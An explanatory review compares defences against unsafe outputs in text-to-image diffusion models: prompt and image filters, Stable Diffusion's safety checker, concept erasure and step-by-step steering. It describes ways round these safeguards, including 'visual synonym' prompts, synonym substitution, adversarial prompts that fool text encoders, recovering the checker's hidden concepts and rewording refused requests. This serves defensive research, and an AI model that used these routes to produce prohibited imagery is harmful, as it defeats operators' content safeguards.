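# Tracing versus blocking unsafe concepts during image generation

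## How a diffusion model makes an image and where a defence can act

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many small steps. Safety researchers test Stable Diffusion most often; FLUX.2, Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage and Z-Image are newer open models that work on the same principle. Any of them can produce nudity, gore and other pictures that their operators do not want to supply. Most defences start with a list of unsafe concepts, which developers screen out of prompts, remove from the model or look for in the finished picture.

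A prompt for spilled red paint contains no word that would be on a list of banned words, yet the picture can look like a bloody scene. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this prompt with "a bloody crime", which a word filter would catch, and "spilled blue paint", which has nearly the same wording as the red paint prompt but gives a harmless picture. The paper calls the red paint prompt a visual synonym, a harmless description whose picture looks like a prohibited one. Adding "red paint" to the list would stop this prompt, but it would also block people who just want a picture of red paint. Lists also have trouble with combinations. *TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) points to pictures that show an identity group with weapons, where neither element is unsafe by itself.

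The question is whether a defence works better if it follows the image as it forms. Blocking means refusing, removing or steering away from unsafe concepts that someone named in advance, regardless of the current image. Tracing means measuring whether the forming image's internal state is moving towards unsafe content, and acting on that measurement. The two differ in what triggers the defence, so a system that pushes every image away from "nudity" at every step is still blocking, because it pushes a landscape as hard as a nude. They also overlap, because a tracing system usually compares the forming image with an anchor, a stored example of an unsafe concept that someone had to choose.

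### From prompt to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) set out the design behind Stable Diffusion. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and producing 50,000 pictures took about five days on one high-end processor. Rombach and colleagues trained one network to compress a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and another to expand the latent back into a picture, so that all the slow diffusion steps happen on the smaller grid. If the compression shrinks each side eightfold, a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions.

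A text encoder first converts the prompt into the text embedding, a sequence of vectors with roughly one per word. The program fills the latent with random numbers. Another network, the denoiser, takes the noisy latent, the text embedding and the current step number, and predicts which part of the latent is noise. The program removes some of the predicted noise and runs the denoiser again on what remains, often 50 times in all. The decoder then expands the latent into pixels in a single pass.

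A diffusion model can make a picture by removing noise from pure noise because of how its denoiser is trained. Engineers mix a known amount of noise into real pictures and adjust the denoiser until it predicts that noise well, which requires it to learn what pictures look like. Given pure noise, the denoiser still splits its input into "noise" and "picture", and over many rounds the picture part grows.

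In symbols, one denoising step is

z(t−1) = F(z(t), ε̂, t)

Here z(t) is the latent at step t, ε̂ is the predicted noise, and F is the sampler, a fixed rule for how much of the predicted noise to remove. The original sampler, whose formula appears in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026), also adds a little fresh randomness at each step. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) introduced a sampler that needs none. It can also skip most of the thousand or so steps used in training, which makes generation 10 to 50 times faster. Without fresh randomness, the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the image, so a defender can rerun a request and change one thing.

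Papers number the denoising steps in opposite directions, which makes them harder to compare. Huang and colleagues count down, so step 0 is the finished latent. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, count up, so the latent after their update 15 of 50 is the one Huang and colleagues would label 35. *Progress*, the share of denoising steps already completed, is 30% at that point in either system. Two models at 30% progress may still have different amounts of noise left if their schedules differ.

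### Guidance and attention heads

To make pictures follow the prompt more closely, Stable Diffusion and many later models use classifier-free guidance. At each step the program runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference. The formula, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, is

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

where c is the prompt, ε(z, c) is the noise prediction with it, ε(z) is the prediction without it, and w sets the strength. Suppose that at one position the prediction is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At w = 2 the guided value is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, which lies well beyond both. One network can supply both predictions if its training covers both cases. Ho and Salimans worked with models that draw from a category label, such as a breed of dog, and they randomly blanked out the label for some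 of the training examples; in a text-to-image model the prompt takes the label's place. Stronger guidance costs variety, as the pictures for a given prompt become more alike.

To apply guidance, the program computes at every step how the prompt changes the network's response. A defender with access to the network's internals can inspect that difference without running the denoiser again, and Li and colleagues build a detector on it.

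The prompt enters the denoiser through attention heads, which move information from one place to another. A cross-attention head scores how well each position in the latent matches each word of the prompt. It turns each position's scores into weights that sum to one, then gives that position the weighted average of the words' vectors. A self-attention head does the same calculation between positions of the latent, so that the parts of the image can fit together. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) describes how averaging the cross-attention weights over all heads and steps produces a map of which word influenced which region.

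Heads specialise to some degree. Stable Diffusion version 1 has 128 cross-attention heads, and Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, ranked them by relevance to each of 34 visual concepts, such as material or animals. They then weakened the heads one by one while the model generated a copper object. When they started with the heads most relevant to material, the copper look was gone after 11 heads. When they started with the least relevant, it lasted until they had weakened 71. This is a single image, but similarity scores over 30 to 150 images per concept showed the same pattern. Park and colleagues caution that a head that does little for one concept may do a great deal for another, so switching off heads to remove one concept may damage others. A defender can be more selective because the heads' outputs are added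 together, which, as Huang and colleagues note, makes it possible to measure one head's contribution separately.

### Recovering the clean estimate

Early in denoising the latent looks like static, and a defender would like to know what it is going to become. Some simple algebra gives a forecast. In the formulation of Song and colleagues, a noisy latent is a weighted sum of the clean latent and noise:

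z(t) = √α · z(0) + √(1−α) · ε

The number α is close to 0 at the start of generation and close to 1 at the end. Solving for z(0), with the predicted noise standing in for the true noise, gives the clean estimate:

ẑ(0) = (z(t) − √(1−α) · ε̂) / √α

If one number in the latent has a clean value of 2 and noise of −0.5, then at α = 0.36 the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and the noisy value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the denoiser predicts the noise exactly, the formula returns (0.8 + 0.4) / 0.6 = 2. If it predicts −0.35 instead, the result is (0.8 + 0.28) / 0.6 = 1.8, which is still close. The same prediction error has a larger effect earlier in generation. The estimate is about 1.27 at α = 0.04 and about 1.97 near the end, at α = 0.96.

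At high noise, many different pictures could correspond to the same latent, so the network's early estimate of the final image tends to be something like their average. *InGuard* (Alibaba, 2026) describes this effect in its own version of the estimate. Broad layout appears first, and Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, likewise warn that fine detail may be unreliable at high noise even though the overall content is already visible. In one *InGuard* example with a fast nine-step model, the decoded estimate shows a recognisable scene after three or four steps (33% to 44% progress), when the latent itself still looks noisy.

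Many recent models predict a "velocity", the direction from noise to picture, instead of the noise. The forecast is then even simpler to calculate, as x(t) + (1 − t) · v, where t runs from 0 for noise to 1 for the picture. (Sakurai and colleagues run t the other way.) Whether the model predicts noise or velocity, the denoiser has already done most of the computation, though decoding the forecast or passing it to a classifier adds some.

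### Five places where a defence can act

| Place | What a defence can examine there | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's words | Refuse or rewrite the request |
| Text embedding | The encoder's numerical version of those words | Refuse, or shift the embedding away from unsafe meanings |
| Weights | The model itself, before any request arrives | Change the model so that it no longer draws a concept |
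| Denoising steps | The latent, the clean estimate, the attention heads, the guidance difference | Stop, steer, or go back and resume |
| Finished image | The picture | Withhold it |

A defence can block at any of the five places, but it can trace only during the denoising steps, because only those steps have an unfinished image to measure. A system may act at several places. *InGuard*, for example, grades the text embedding, adjusts it for borderline requests and checks the clean estimate midway through denoising.

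Later checks have more evidence but come after more computation. Checks on the prompt and the embedding take little computation, but no image exists yet, so wording such as "red paint" gets through. A check on the finished image has the most evidence, but the computation is already done and the only remedy is to discard the image. Stopping at 30% progress, as Li and colleagues do, saves 35 of 50 updates. Changing the weights adds no computation to a request, but Sakurai and colleagues object that developers must repeat the work whenever policy changes and that it can damage unrelated images. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) survey this approach in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* and sort the methods by whether they act on the text encoder, the cross-attention or the rest of the denoiser.

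Where a defence can act also depends on access to the model. Anyone who runs a service on top of someone else's model can filter prompts and finished images, but acting at the three places in between requires at least some control over the model's internals.

### How the tests keep score

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts meant to produce unsafe images that do so. With no defence, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.65 on the violent visual synonyms of Huang and colleagues, so 65% of the images counted as violent. A defence should lower this rate, but a model that returned a blank image for every prompt would score zero, so researchers also measure how a defence affects harmless images.

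They mostly use two numbers for that. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real photographs. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) gives the usual reading that a lower FID means better and more realistic images. The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt, using a separate network trained to match pictures with captions, and higher is better. FID values from different papers are not directly comparable. Huang and colleagues report 68.58 for undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 1,000 captions, while Sakurai and colleagues report 12.92 for the same model with their strongest defence switched on, using a set of 30,000. FID tends to be higher on small samples, so the gap is not evidence that the defence improved the images.

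Systems that only detect unsafe requests need a different measure, because a detector that flags everything will catch every unsafe request. Li and colleagues fix the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a detector flags, at 5%. They set the detector's threshold so that it flags at most 15 of 300 harmless prompts, then count how many unsafe prompts it catches. This allows a fair comparison between detectors, but 5% would be high in practice. On a service where one request in a thousand is unsafe, there would be about 50 false alarms for each unsafe request.

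Nearly all these figures depend on an automatic classifier that labels images as safe or unsafe, and the classifiers are less accurate than two decimal places suggest. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares three classifiers with the agreed labels of two people who judged 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker matched those labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and a service called the Moderation API on 89.2%. Huang and colleagues take their violence classifier from the Unsafe Diffusion work. Its accuracy could be higher or lower on violence alone or on other images, but a difference of two or three points between defences deserves little weight.

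The classifier's settings matter as much as the choice of classifier. NudeNet, the usual detector for nudity, reports a confidence for each exposed body part. Huang and colleagues count an image as unsafe above 0.5, and their list of parts includes feet, armpits and bellies. *Beyond the Safety Tax* counts only genitalia, breasts and buttocks. An image of someone walking barefoot on a beach could therefore count as a successful attack under the first list but not the second. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises the threshold to 0.8 because NudeNet flags too many harmless images at lower values.

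Rankings within a single paper are more reliable than the raw numbers. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues scored their images with another classifier, LlavaGuard, then rescored them with three more. The methods ranked in nearly the same order each time, with rank correlations of at least 0.90.

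## Filters on the prompt and the finished image

The simplest form of blocking leaves the image model unchanged and checks the prompt before generation or the finished image afterward. The most basic check searches each prompt for words on a banned list and refuses the request if it finds one. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the image services Midjourney and Leonardo.ai appear to filter prompts this way.

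Liu and colleagues used a list of 578 harmful concepts to filter prompts written by a language model, half of them harmful and half harmless. The filter classified 80.5% of all prompts correctly when the harmful ones named a listed concept, but only 54.9% when the language model replaced the concept with a synonym. A filter that let every prompt through would score 50%.

### Comparing meanings

Latent Guard, proposed by Liu and colleagues, keeps the list but compares the meaning of the prompt with the meaning of each concept on it. The generator's text encoder already turns each prompt into an embedding, and a harmful prompt's embedding should lie near that of the concept it contains. In practice, the other words in the prompt also affect its embedding and obscure the concept. Latent Guard therefore adds a small network that weighs each word by its relevance to the concept. For the concept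 "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", the network should give most of the weight to "murdered".

This network learned from harmful prompts paired with nearly identical harmless ones, such as "a man gets kissed". Training pulls the harmful prompt's vector towards the concept's vector and pushes the harmless one away. Without the harmless prompts, the AUC on synonyms dropped from 0.914 to 0.607. AUC is the chance that a filter rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

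The blocking rule is

block if D(h(c), h(p, c)) < γ for any concept c on the list

where h(c) is the concept's vector, h(p, c) is the prompt's vector as weighted for that concept, and γ is the threshold. D is the cosine distance, which is small when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. With this rule, accuracy was 86.8% on prompts that named the concept and 82.8% on synonyms. Checking a prompt against all 578 concepts took about a millisecond. A language model with seven billion parameters, which Liu and colleagues tried as an alternative filter, needed 383 milliseconds and did worse on both tests, although it did better on prompts crafted to mislead the text encoder (86.7% against 82.9%).

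An operator can add a concept to Latent Guard's list without retraining the filter, but someone still has to think of the concept. On a separate collection of prompts, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 60.0% when Liu and colleagues removed half the concepts from the list, and to 54.8% when they kept only a tenth.

*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) translates a prompt's embedding back into plain text, because a prompt crafted to evade filters can look like nonsense to a person while its embedding carries the same meaning as an explicit request. The translation comes from a language model trained on ordinary web captions, without any crafted prompts. The system searches the translation for banned words and measures how similar it is to what the user typed. An ordinary prompt should come back almost unchanged, so a large difference is suspicious. The system runs these checks alongside the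 denoiser and can halt it partway, but this is still blocking because the decision depends only on the prompt.

Across six collections of unsafe prompts, GuardT2I had an average AUC of 96.8%, against 91.5% for OpenAI's moderation service. GuardT2I did much worse in tests by Li and colleagues, who built a rival detector called CSTI. With false positives held at 5%, GuardT2I and Latent Guard each caught only about 40% of unsafe prompts on average, while CSTI caught over 90%. The choice of measure may explain part of the gap, because AUC averages over every possible threshold, so a filter with a high AUC can still miss many unsafe prompts at the strict threshold a service would need.

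Neither method will probably help much with visual synonyms. The embedding of "spilled red paint" represents red paint, and an accurate translation would leave the phrase unchanged.

### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

A check on the finished picture could in principle catch the red paint. Stable Diffusion comes with such a checker, and anyone can read its code. In the version that Hugging Face (2023) publishes, the image encoder of CLIP, the network behind the CLIP score, turns the finished picture into a vector. The program compares this vector with 17 stored vectors, one for each unwanted concept, and calculates for each

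score = cosine similarity − threshold + adjustment

Each concept has its own threshold, and the adjustment is normally zero. If any of the 17 scores is above zero, the program replaces the picture with a black one.

Suppose vectors had only three numbers (real ones have hundreds), the picture's vector was (0.8, 0.6, 0) and one concept's was (0, 0.28, 0.96). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.28 + 0 × 0.96 = 0.168. Subtracting a threshold of 0.175 gives a score of −0.007, and the user receives the picture. The checker also stores three "special care" vectors. If the picture is too close to one of them, the adjustment added to the score rises to 0.01 for all 17 concepts. The example's score would then be 0.003, and the user would receive a black square.

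The code does not reveal what the 17 concepts are. The contributor natolambert explains in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the model's documentation, that the developers hid them to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) recovered the concepts in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* and found that all 17 concern sex or nudity rather than violence. The checker therefore does not help with the red paint, even though it examines the picture.

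Stable Diffusion's safety checker also blocks harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden" or "a man". Boykis (2022) points out that people set the thresholds by hand. According to a comment in the code, raising the adjustment will make the filter stronger but will also catch more harmless images. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* does little to explain how the developers chose the settings, and its entries for the model's description, developer and licence all read "More information needed".

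### Five filters on one set of prompts

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark published at the AAAI conference in 2026, compared filters across a much wider range of harms. They drew up a taxonomy from the usage policies of seven companies and image platforms. It has 6 categories, divided into 14 subcategories:

- pornography: explicit and borderline
- violence: weapons and conflict, and bloody content
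- disturbing content: terrifying, and other
- illegal activities: drugs, illegal trade, theft and robbery, and other
- copyright infringement: logos and cartoon characters
- political sensitivity: political figures and political metaphors

The researchers collected 12,251 prompts, rewrote them for clarity and removed near-duplicates. People then checked the pictures that two recent models made from the prompts, and the researchers dropped any prompt whose pictures lacked the intended harm, leaving 6,432. In the tests, an attack counts as successful if at least one of a prompt's two pictures is harmful, so success rates are higher than they would be with one picture per prompt.

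The table gives the share of prompts that still produced a harmful picture with Stable Diffusion 1.4. NSFW-T classifies prompts, while NSFW-I and Q16 classify pictures. The fifth filter combines the other four.

| Filter | Explicit pornography | Bloody content | Logos | Political figures | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 67.6% | 73.7% | 91.4% | 79.0% |
| Word list | 2.1% | 11.6% | 2.3% | 17.8% | 11.9% |
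| NSFW-T | 1.3% | 26.1% | 62.7% | 30.7% | 24.7% |
| NSFW-I | 17.2% | 67.0% | 73.7% | 91.2% | 66.2% |
| Q16 | 83.4% | 18.0% | 72.0% | 75.7% | 51.0% |
| All four | 0.0% | 11.2% | 2.3% | 17.7% | 8.9% |

(The paper prints an average of 17.0% for NSFW-T, but its 14 figures for that filter average 24.7%.)

NSFW-I has almost no effect outside pornography, while Q16 is weak on pornography. The word list does better than either, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are generally easier to identify in prompts than in pictures. But their set-up favours that conclusion. They had rewritten every prompt to make its harm clear, and they wrote the word list for this benchmark because existing lists missed too many of its categories. The word list that Liu and colleagues tested was almost useless once the wording changed. The list in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* also let harmful pictures through in many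 categories when attack programs had rewritten the prompts to evade filters, and even the combined filter did not stop them all.

The main results also leave out false positives. A list long enough to catch brands and politicians presumably blocks many harmless requests too, so an operator would want to know the false positive rate as well as the 11.9% figure before using the list.

### What services disclose

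OpenAI (2025) lists two checks on requests to the image generator in GPT-4o. The chat model can decline to start the generator, and if the generator does start, text and image classifiers can still block the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the checks for a successor. Classifiers refuse some requests before they reach the generator. A "safety reasoning model" then checks any pictures the user supplied, and checks the generated picture before the user can see it.

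OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), dated 8 September, describes the same foundations with added safeguards. OpenAI also filters the training data for these models, a step that comes before any check on a request. It takes a similar approach to video. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, safety models examine prompts, output frames and audio transcripts.

Liu and colleagues note that many other services do not disclose how their safety measures work, so the researchers had to build their own versions of commercial filters to compare with Latent Guard. The lack of disclosure also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a service's filter is better or worse than the ones in published tests.

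### Why operators use filters anyway

Filters use little compute. Stable Diffusion takes seconds to make a picture, so a one-millisecond check on the prompt adds almost no time, and refusing a prompt saves all the compute needed to generate the picture. Word lists and checks on finished pictures also need no access to the model, whereas Latent Guard and GuardT2I work on the output of the generator's text encoder.

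Some filters are easy to audit too. A reviewer can read the whole word list and link any refusal to the word that caused it. GuardT2I's translated prompt provides a similar record. Stable Diffusion's checker is harder to audit because it can report only the index number of a hidden concept and a score.

A check on the finished picture saves no computation, because the image has already been generated. A more awkward problem, which prompt filters share, is that a refusal helps users get around the filter. A user who gets a black square learns that the request was blocked and can reword it until something passes, learning a little more about what the filter allows with each attempt.

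### Returning an edited picture

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, try to remove that signal. Their system, DDiffusion, returns an image even when it classifies the prompt as unsafe, but blurs the harmful parts first.

The system first compares the prompt's embedding with stored examples of harmful and harmless prompts. Using 11 neighbours makes the judgement more stable than relying on the single closest match. In tests, one harmless prompt had an explicit concept as its nearest neighbour because of a suggestive verb, but the system correctly did not intervene.

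If the prompt looks unsafe, DDiffusion generates the full picture without showing it to the user. It converts the picture back into a latent, divides the latent into a grid of patches and adds noise to one patch at a time. After each change, it decodes the result and measures how much the picture's similarity to the harmful concept has dropped. A large drop means the patch contributed to the harm. The system then picks the cut-off that best separates large drops from small ones, and blurs the areas above it. Despite its name, DDiffusion filters a finished picture, and doing so takes a lot of computation. An 8 by 8 grid would need 64 extra decodings for every flagged request.

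Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested DDiffusion only on nudity. They used the detector NudeNet to count exposed body parts, and report that DDiffusion removed between 96.7% and 99.7% of them on four collections of prompts, compared with 71.2% to 74.7% for Stable Diffusion's safety checker. Harmless pictures matched their captions almost as well as before, with the CLIP score falling from 24.56 to 24.45.

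The results are hard to reconcile, however. The removal rate is 99.5% in one table and 92.8% in another, on what appears to be the same collection. A version that blocked every flagged prompt had a removal rate of only 74.5%, although the system flags about 99% of such prompts and should have removed nearly everything. When Stable Diffusion's checker was used to evaluate the pictures, between 14% and 20% of the unsafe prompts still produced harmful ones at the default setting. The example pictures are also puzzling because they show figures in new clothes and poses, which blurring cannot produce.

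The claim about probing is also untested, because all the prompts came from fixed collections and nobody adjusted them in response to DDiffusion's output. A persistent user may learn more from a blurred patch than from a black square, because the patch shows which part of the picture set off the filter. A convincing safe substitute would reveal less, and *SafeGuider*, which works with both Stable Diffusion and Flux, aims to provide one by answering an unsafe prompt with a safe and meaningful picture.

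## Removing named concepts from the model or steering away from them

Filters do not change what the image model can draw, so anyone who has a copy of the model can switch them off and get the unsafe picture. Developers can also block unsafe concepts inside the model itself. Concept erasure changes the model's weights so that it no longer draws a concept. Safety guidance steers each image away from the concept while the model is generating it, without changing the weights.

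### Erasing a concept from the weights

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs only the name of the concept and no pictures of it. It turns classifier-free guidance around, by training the model to reverse the difference that the concept's name makes to the noise prediction. The training target is

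ε′(z, c) ← ε(z) − η · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

where c is the concept's name, ε is a frozen copy of the original model, ε′ is the copy in training, and η sets the strength. Suppose the original model predicts 0.20 at some position without a prompt and 0.30 with the prompt "nudity". At η = 1 the new model should predict 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 for "nudity", so asking for the concept now moves the image away from it.

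To train the new copy, the program uses it to partly denoise an image of the concept, then runs the frozen copy on the result with and without the concept's name. The program combines the two predictions into the target and repeats the process 1,000 times.

The effect of removing a concept also depends on which weights are retrained. Retraining only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, removes a concept mainly when the prompt names it. This suits artists' styles, because Van Gogh's style can be removed with little change to other painters' styles. Gandikota and colleagues retrained the other layers to remove nudity, because many prompts that lead to nude images never mention it.

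I2P is a collection of 4,703 prompts from real users that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. On these prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 made 796 images with exposed body parts, and the erased model made 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 processor-hours to train on filtered data, still made 417.

Stronger erasure did more damage to other pictures. At η = 1, ESD removed 83% of the nudity, and a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects in the model's pictures fell by 7%. At η = 10, it removed 92%, but accuracy fell by 34%. Erasing an object was also imprecise. Gandikota and colleagues made ten models, each with one kind of object erased. On average, recognition fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased object and to 63.2% for the other nine. The model with "church" erased often left out the crosses but generated the rest of the building.

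Later tests of ESD disagree widely. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used it to erase twenty unsafe terms at once, and the share of harmful pictures on I2P fell only from 42.2% to 42.0%. *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured a drop from 34.69% to 31.15% on the sexual prompts in I2P, but also quotes another team's figure of 12.2% for ESD across all seven I2P categories, against 35.6% with no defence. The teams probably differed in which layers they retrained and what text they used as the concept. Given this spread, the original 83% is not a reliable estimate of what an operator would get.

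Gandikota and colleagues presented erasure as permanent, and therefore as a way to make a model's weights safe to distribute. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) points out that research on erasure has paid little attention to whether concepts stay erased after later fine-tuning. Researchers still use the method for comparison, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version for newer models that predict a velocity instead of noise. Erasure helps little when the concept's name does not capture the harm. Erasing "blood" may not change how a model draws red paint, and a hateful pairing of an identity group with weapons may contain no single concept to erase.

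### Steering away at every step

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, apply the same arithmetic during generation instead of during training. Their method, usually called SLD, adds a third noise prediction to the two that classifier-free guidance already makes:

ε̃ = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(z, u) − ε(z)]

Here p is the user's prompt, s is the guidance strength and u is a text of twenty unsafe terms, from "hate" to "cruelty". Although u is fixed, the direction changes at every step because the program recomputes ε(z, u) from the current latent.

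The factor μ acts as a gate on each number in the latent. It is zero unless ε(z, p) − ε(z, u) is below a threshold λ. Once the gate opens, μ grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a maximum of 1. (The printed formula contains a "max" where the explanation describes a cap.)

Suppose that at one position the prediction is 0.20 with no prompt, 0.30 with the user's prompt and 0.32 with the unsafe text. Ordinary guidance at s = 7.5 would give 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. The method's medium setting has λ = 0.01, and 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02 is below that, so the gate opens. With μ at its cap of 1, γ is 0.12 and the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.05. If the unsafe text had predicted 0.15, the gate would have stayed shut and the value would have remained 0.95. (The full method also carries over part of the correction from earlier steps.)

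The gate makes SLD respond a little to what the model is generating. At the strongest setting, however, λ is 1.0, more than thirty times the top of the range Schramowski and colleagues recommend. The gate is then open almost everywhere, so the method steers nearly every image, including harmless ones, away from the unsafe text.

The weaker settings start only after 7 to 15 steps, so that the composition can form first. The weakest setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. In nude images, the medium setting may add a bikini, and the stronger ones may add something closer to a dress.

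Schramowski and colleagues created I2P to test SLD, and generated ten images for each prompt. Without a defence, 39% of the images were inappropriate. That fell to 19% at SLD's medium setting and 9% at its strongest, and the researchers suspect that most of the remaining 9% were false alarms by the classifiers. Only 1.5% of the prompts counted as toxic in their wording, so a word filter would have missed most of the problem. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt "japanese body" produced nudity more than 75% of the time, compared with an average of 35% for fifty countries. With SLD's strong setting, the figures were 12.0% and 9.25%.

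Steering seemed to reduce image quality only slightly. FID rose from 14.43 to 18.76 at the strongest setting, but about 63% of users rated the steered pictures as good as the originals or better. The third prediction adds about 50% more computation to each step. Anyone who runs an open model can also leave the steering off, which is why Gandikota and colleagues preferred to change the weights.

### Redirecting the prompt's summary

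TRCE, from Chen and colleagues, is a more recent erasure method that changes how the model processes the prompt and then how it starts generating the image. The text encoder places an end-of-text token after the last word, and this token's vector summarizes the whole prompt. If a prompt suggests something sexual without using an obvious keyword, the summary should still contain that suggestion.

To erase "sexual", Chen and colleagues had a language model list 20 synonyms, which they put into 15 sentence templates to get 300 unsafe prompts. Each has a safe counterpart, with a phrase such as "a person wearing clothes" in place of the unsafe one. They then replaced each matrix W that carries prompt information into the cross-attention layers with a new matrix W′ that minimises

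Σ ‖W′e(unsafe) − W e(safe)‖² + η · Σ ‖W′e(other) − W e(other)‖²

where each e is an end-of-text vector. The first sum makes the new model treat an unsafe summary as the old one treated its safe counterpart. The second keeps the response to unrelated prompts the same, and η sets how much that counts. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so the first stage needs no gradual training.

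In the second stage, Chen and colleagues train the model's early noise predictions. They save half-formed latents from the first half of denoising, when the original model is working on unsafe prompts and the outline of the picture is taking shape. For each latent, the original model supplies one target that leads towards the safe concept and one that leads towards the unsafe concept. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

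max(‖ε̂ − f(safe)‖² − ‖ε̂ − f(unsafe)‖² + m, 0)

where ε̂ is the new model's prediction and m is a margin. With m = 0.2 and squared distances of 0.8 from the safe target and 0.9 from the unsafe one, the loss is 0.1 and training continues to move the prediction. If the distance from the safe target falls to 0.5, the loss is zero. A second term keeps the model's predictions without a prompt close to the original's. This stage takes about five minutes on one graphics processor.

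TRCE cut the share of sexual I2P prompts that produced nudity from 34.69% to 1.29%. The first stage alone left 5.05% and the second alone left 13.86%, because an unsafe prompt continues to influence the image in the later steps. When Chen and colleagues redirected the keyword tokens rather than the summary token, the first stage left 22.8% instead of 5.05%. On P4D, a set of adversarial prompts, TRCE cut the attack success rate from 84% to 2%.

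TRCE uses the order in which an image forms, but only during training. After training, nothing measures the image the model is making, so TRCE is still a form of blocking.

### Why a longer list can protect less

An operator usually wants to prevent several kinds of harm at once, and the obvious way to do that with SLD is to list them all in the unsafe text. Xiang and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that still produced a harmful picture.

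| What SLD steers away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering the model away from sexual content stopped almost all of the sexual prompts from producing harmful images. When the model was steered away from all seven categories, including sexual content, nearly half of those prompts still produced harmful images. Steering away from hate alone led to more harmful images than not steering at all.

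Averaging two directions that partly oppose each other weakens both. For example, suppose a = (1, 0) leads away from sexual content and b = (−0.6, 0.8) leads away from hate, each with length 1. Their average is (0.2, 0.4). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives the distance the average moves the image along each direction: 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.2 along a, and 0.2 × (−0.6) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.2 along b. Each push has lost four fifths of its strength, whereas it would have lost half if the two directions had been at right angles.

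The operator could restore both pushes in full by multiplying the average by five, but the total push would then be (1, 2), which is more than twice as long as either original and likely to disturb the picture more. Steering away from hate could also increase nudity in this example, because b applied alone moves the image by −0.6 along a, which is towards sexual content.

The example simplifies SLD, which joins all the terms into one text instead of averaging separate directions. Xiang and colleagues therefore measured how much of each category's direction remained in the merged one. On sexual prompts, merging made the direction away from sexual content much weaker, by an amount that varied from step to step.

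The supplement to *When Safety Collides* reports the same problem on Stable Diffusion 3, though less severely. When the model was steered away from sexual content alone, 7.8% of sexual prompts produced harmful images, compared with 18.2% when it was steered away from all categories. The problem also appears in SAFREE, which removes the unsafe part of the prompt's embedding and leaves the latent unchanged. The number of terms seems to matter less than the mix of categories. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, steering away from every term in a more specific 42-term list left 25.8% of sexual prompts producing harmful images, compared with 48.8% for the twenty-term list and 2.8% for only the sexual terms in the 42-term list.

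Xiang and colleagues steer away from one category at a time. At each step, the program compares how the user's prompt changes the noise prediction with how each category's terms would change it. It then applies SLD using only the category whose change is closest in direction to the prompt's. On a broad set of 3,443 prompts, this reduced the harmful share from 25.2% to 9.8%, with almost no change in FID or CLIP score. Some of that gain reflects a poor starting list of terms. When the researchers replaced the terms with synonyms, the harmful share fell only from 14.8% with ordinary SLD to 10.6% with their method.

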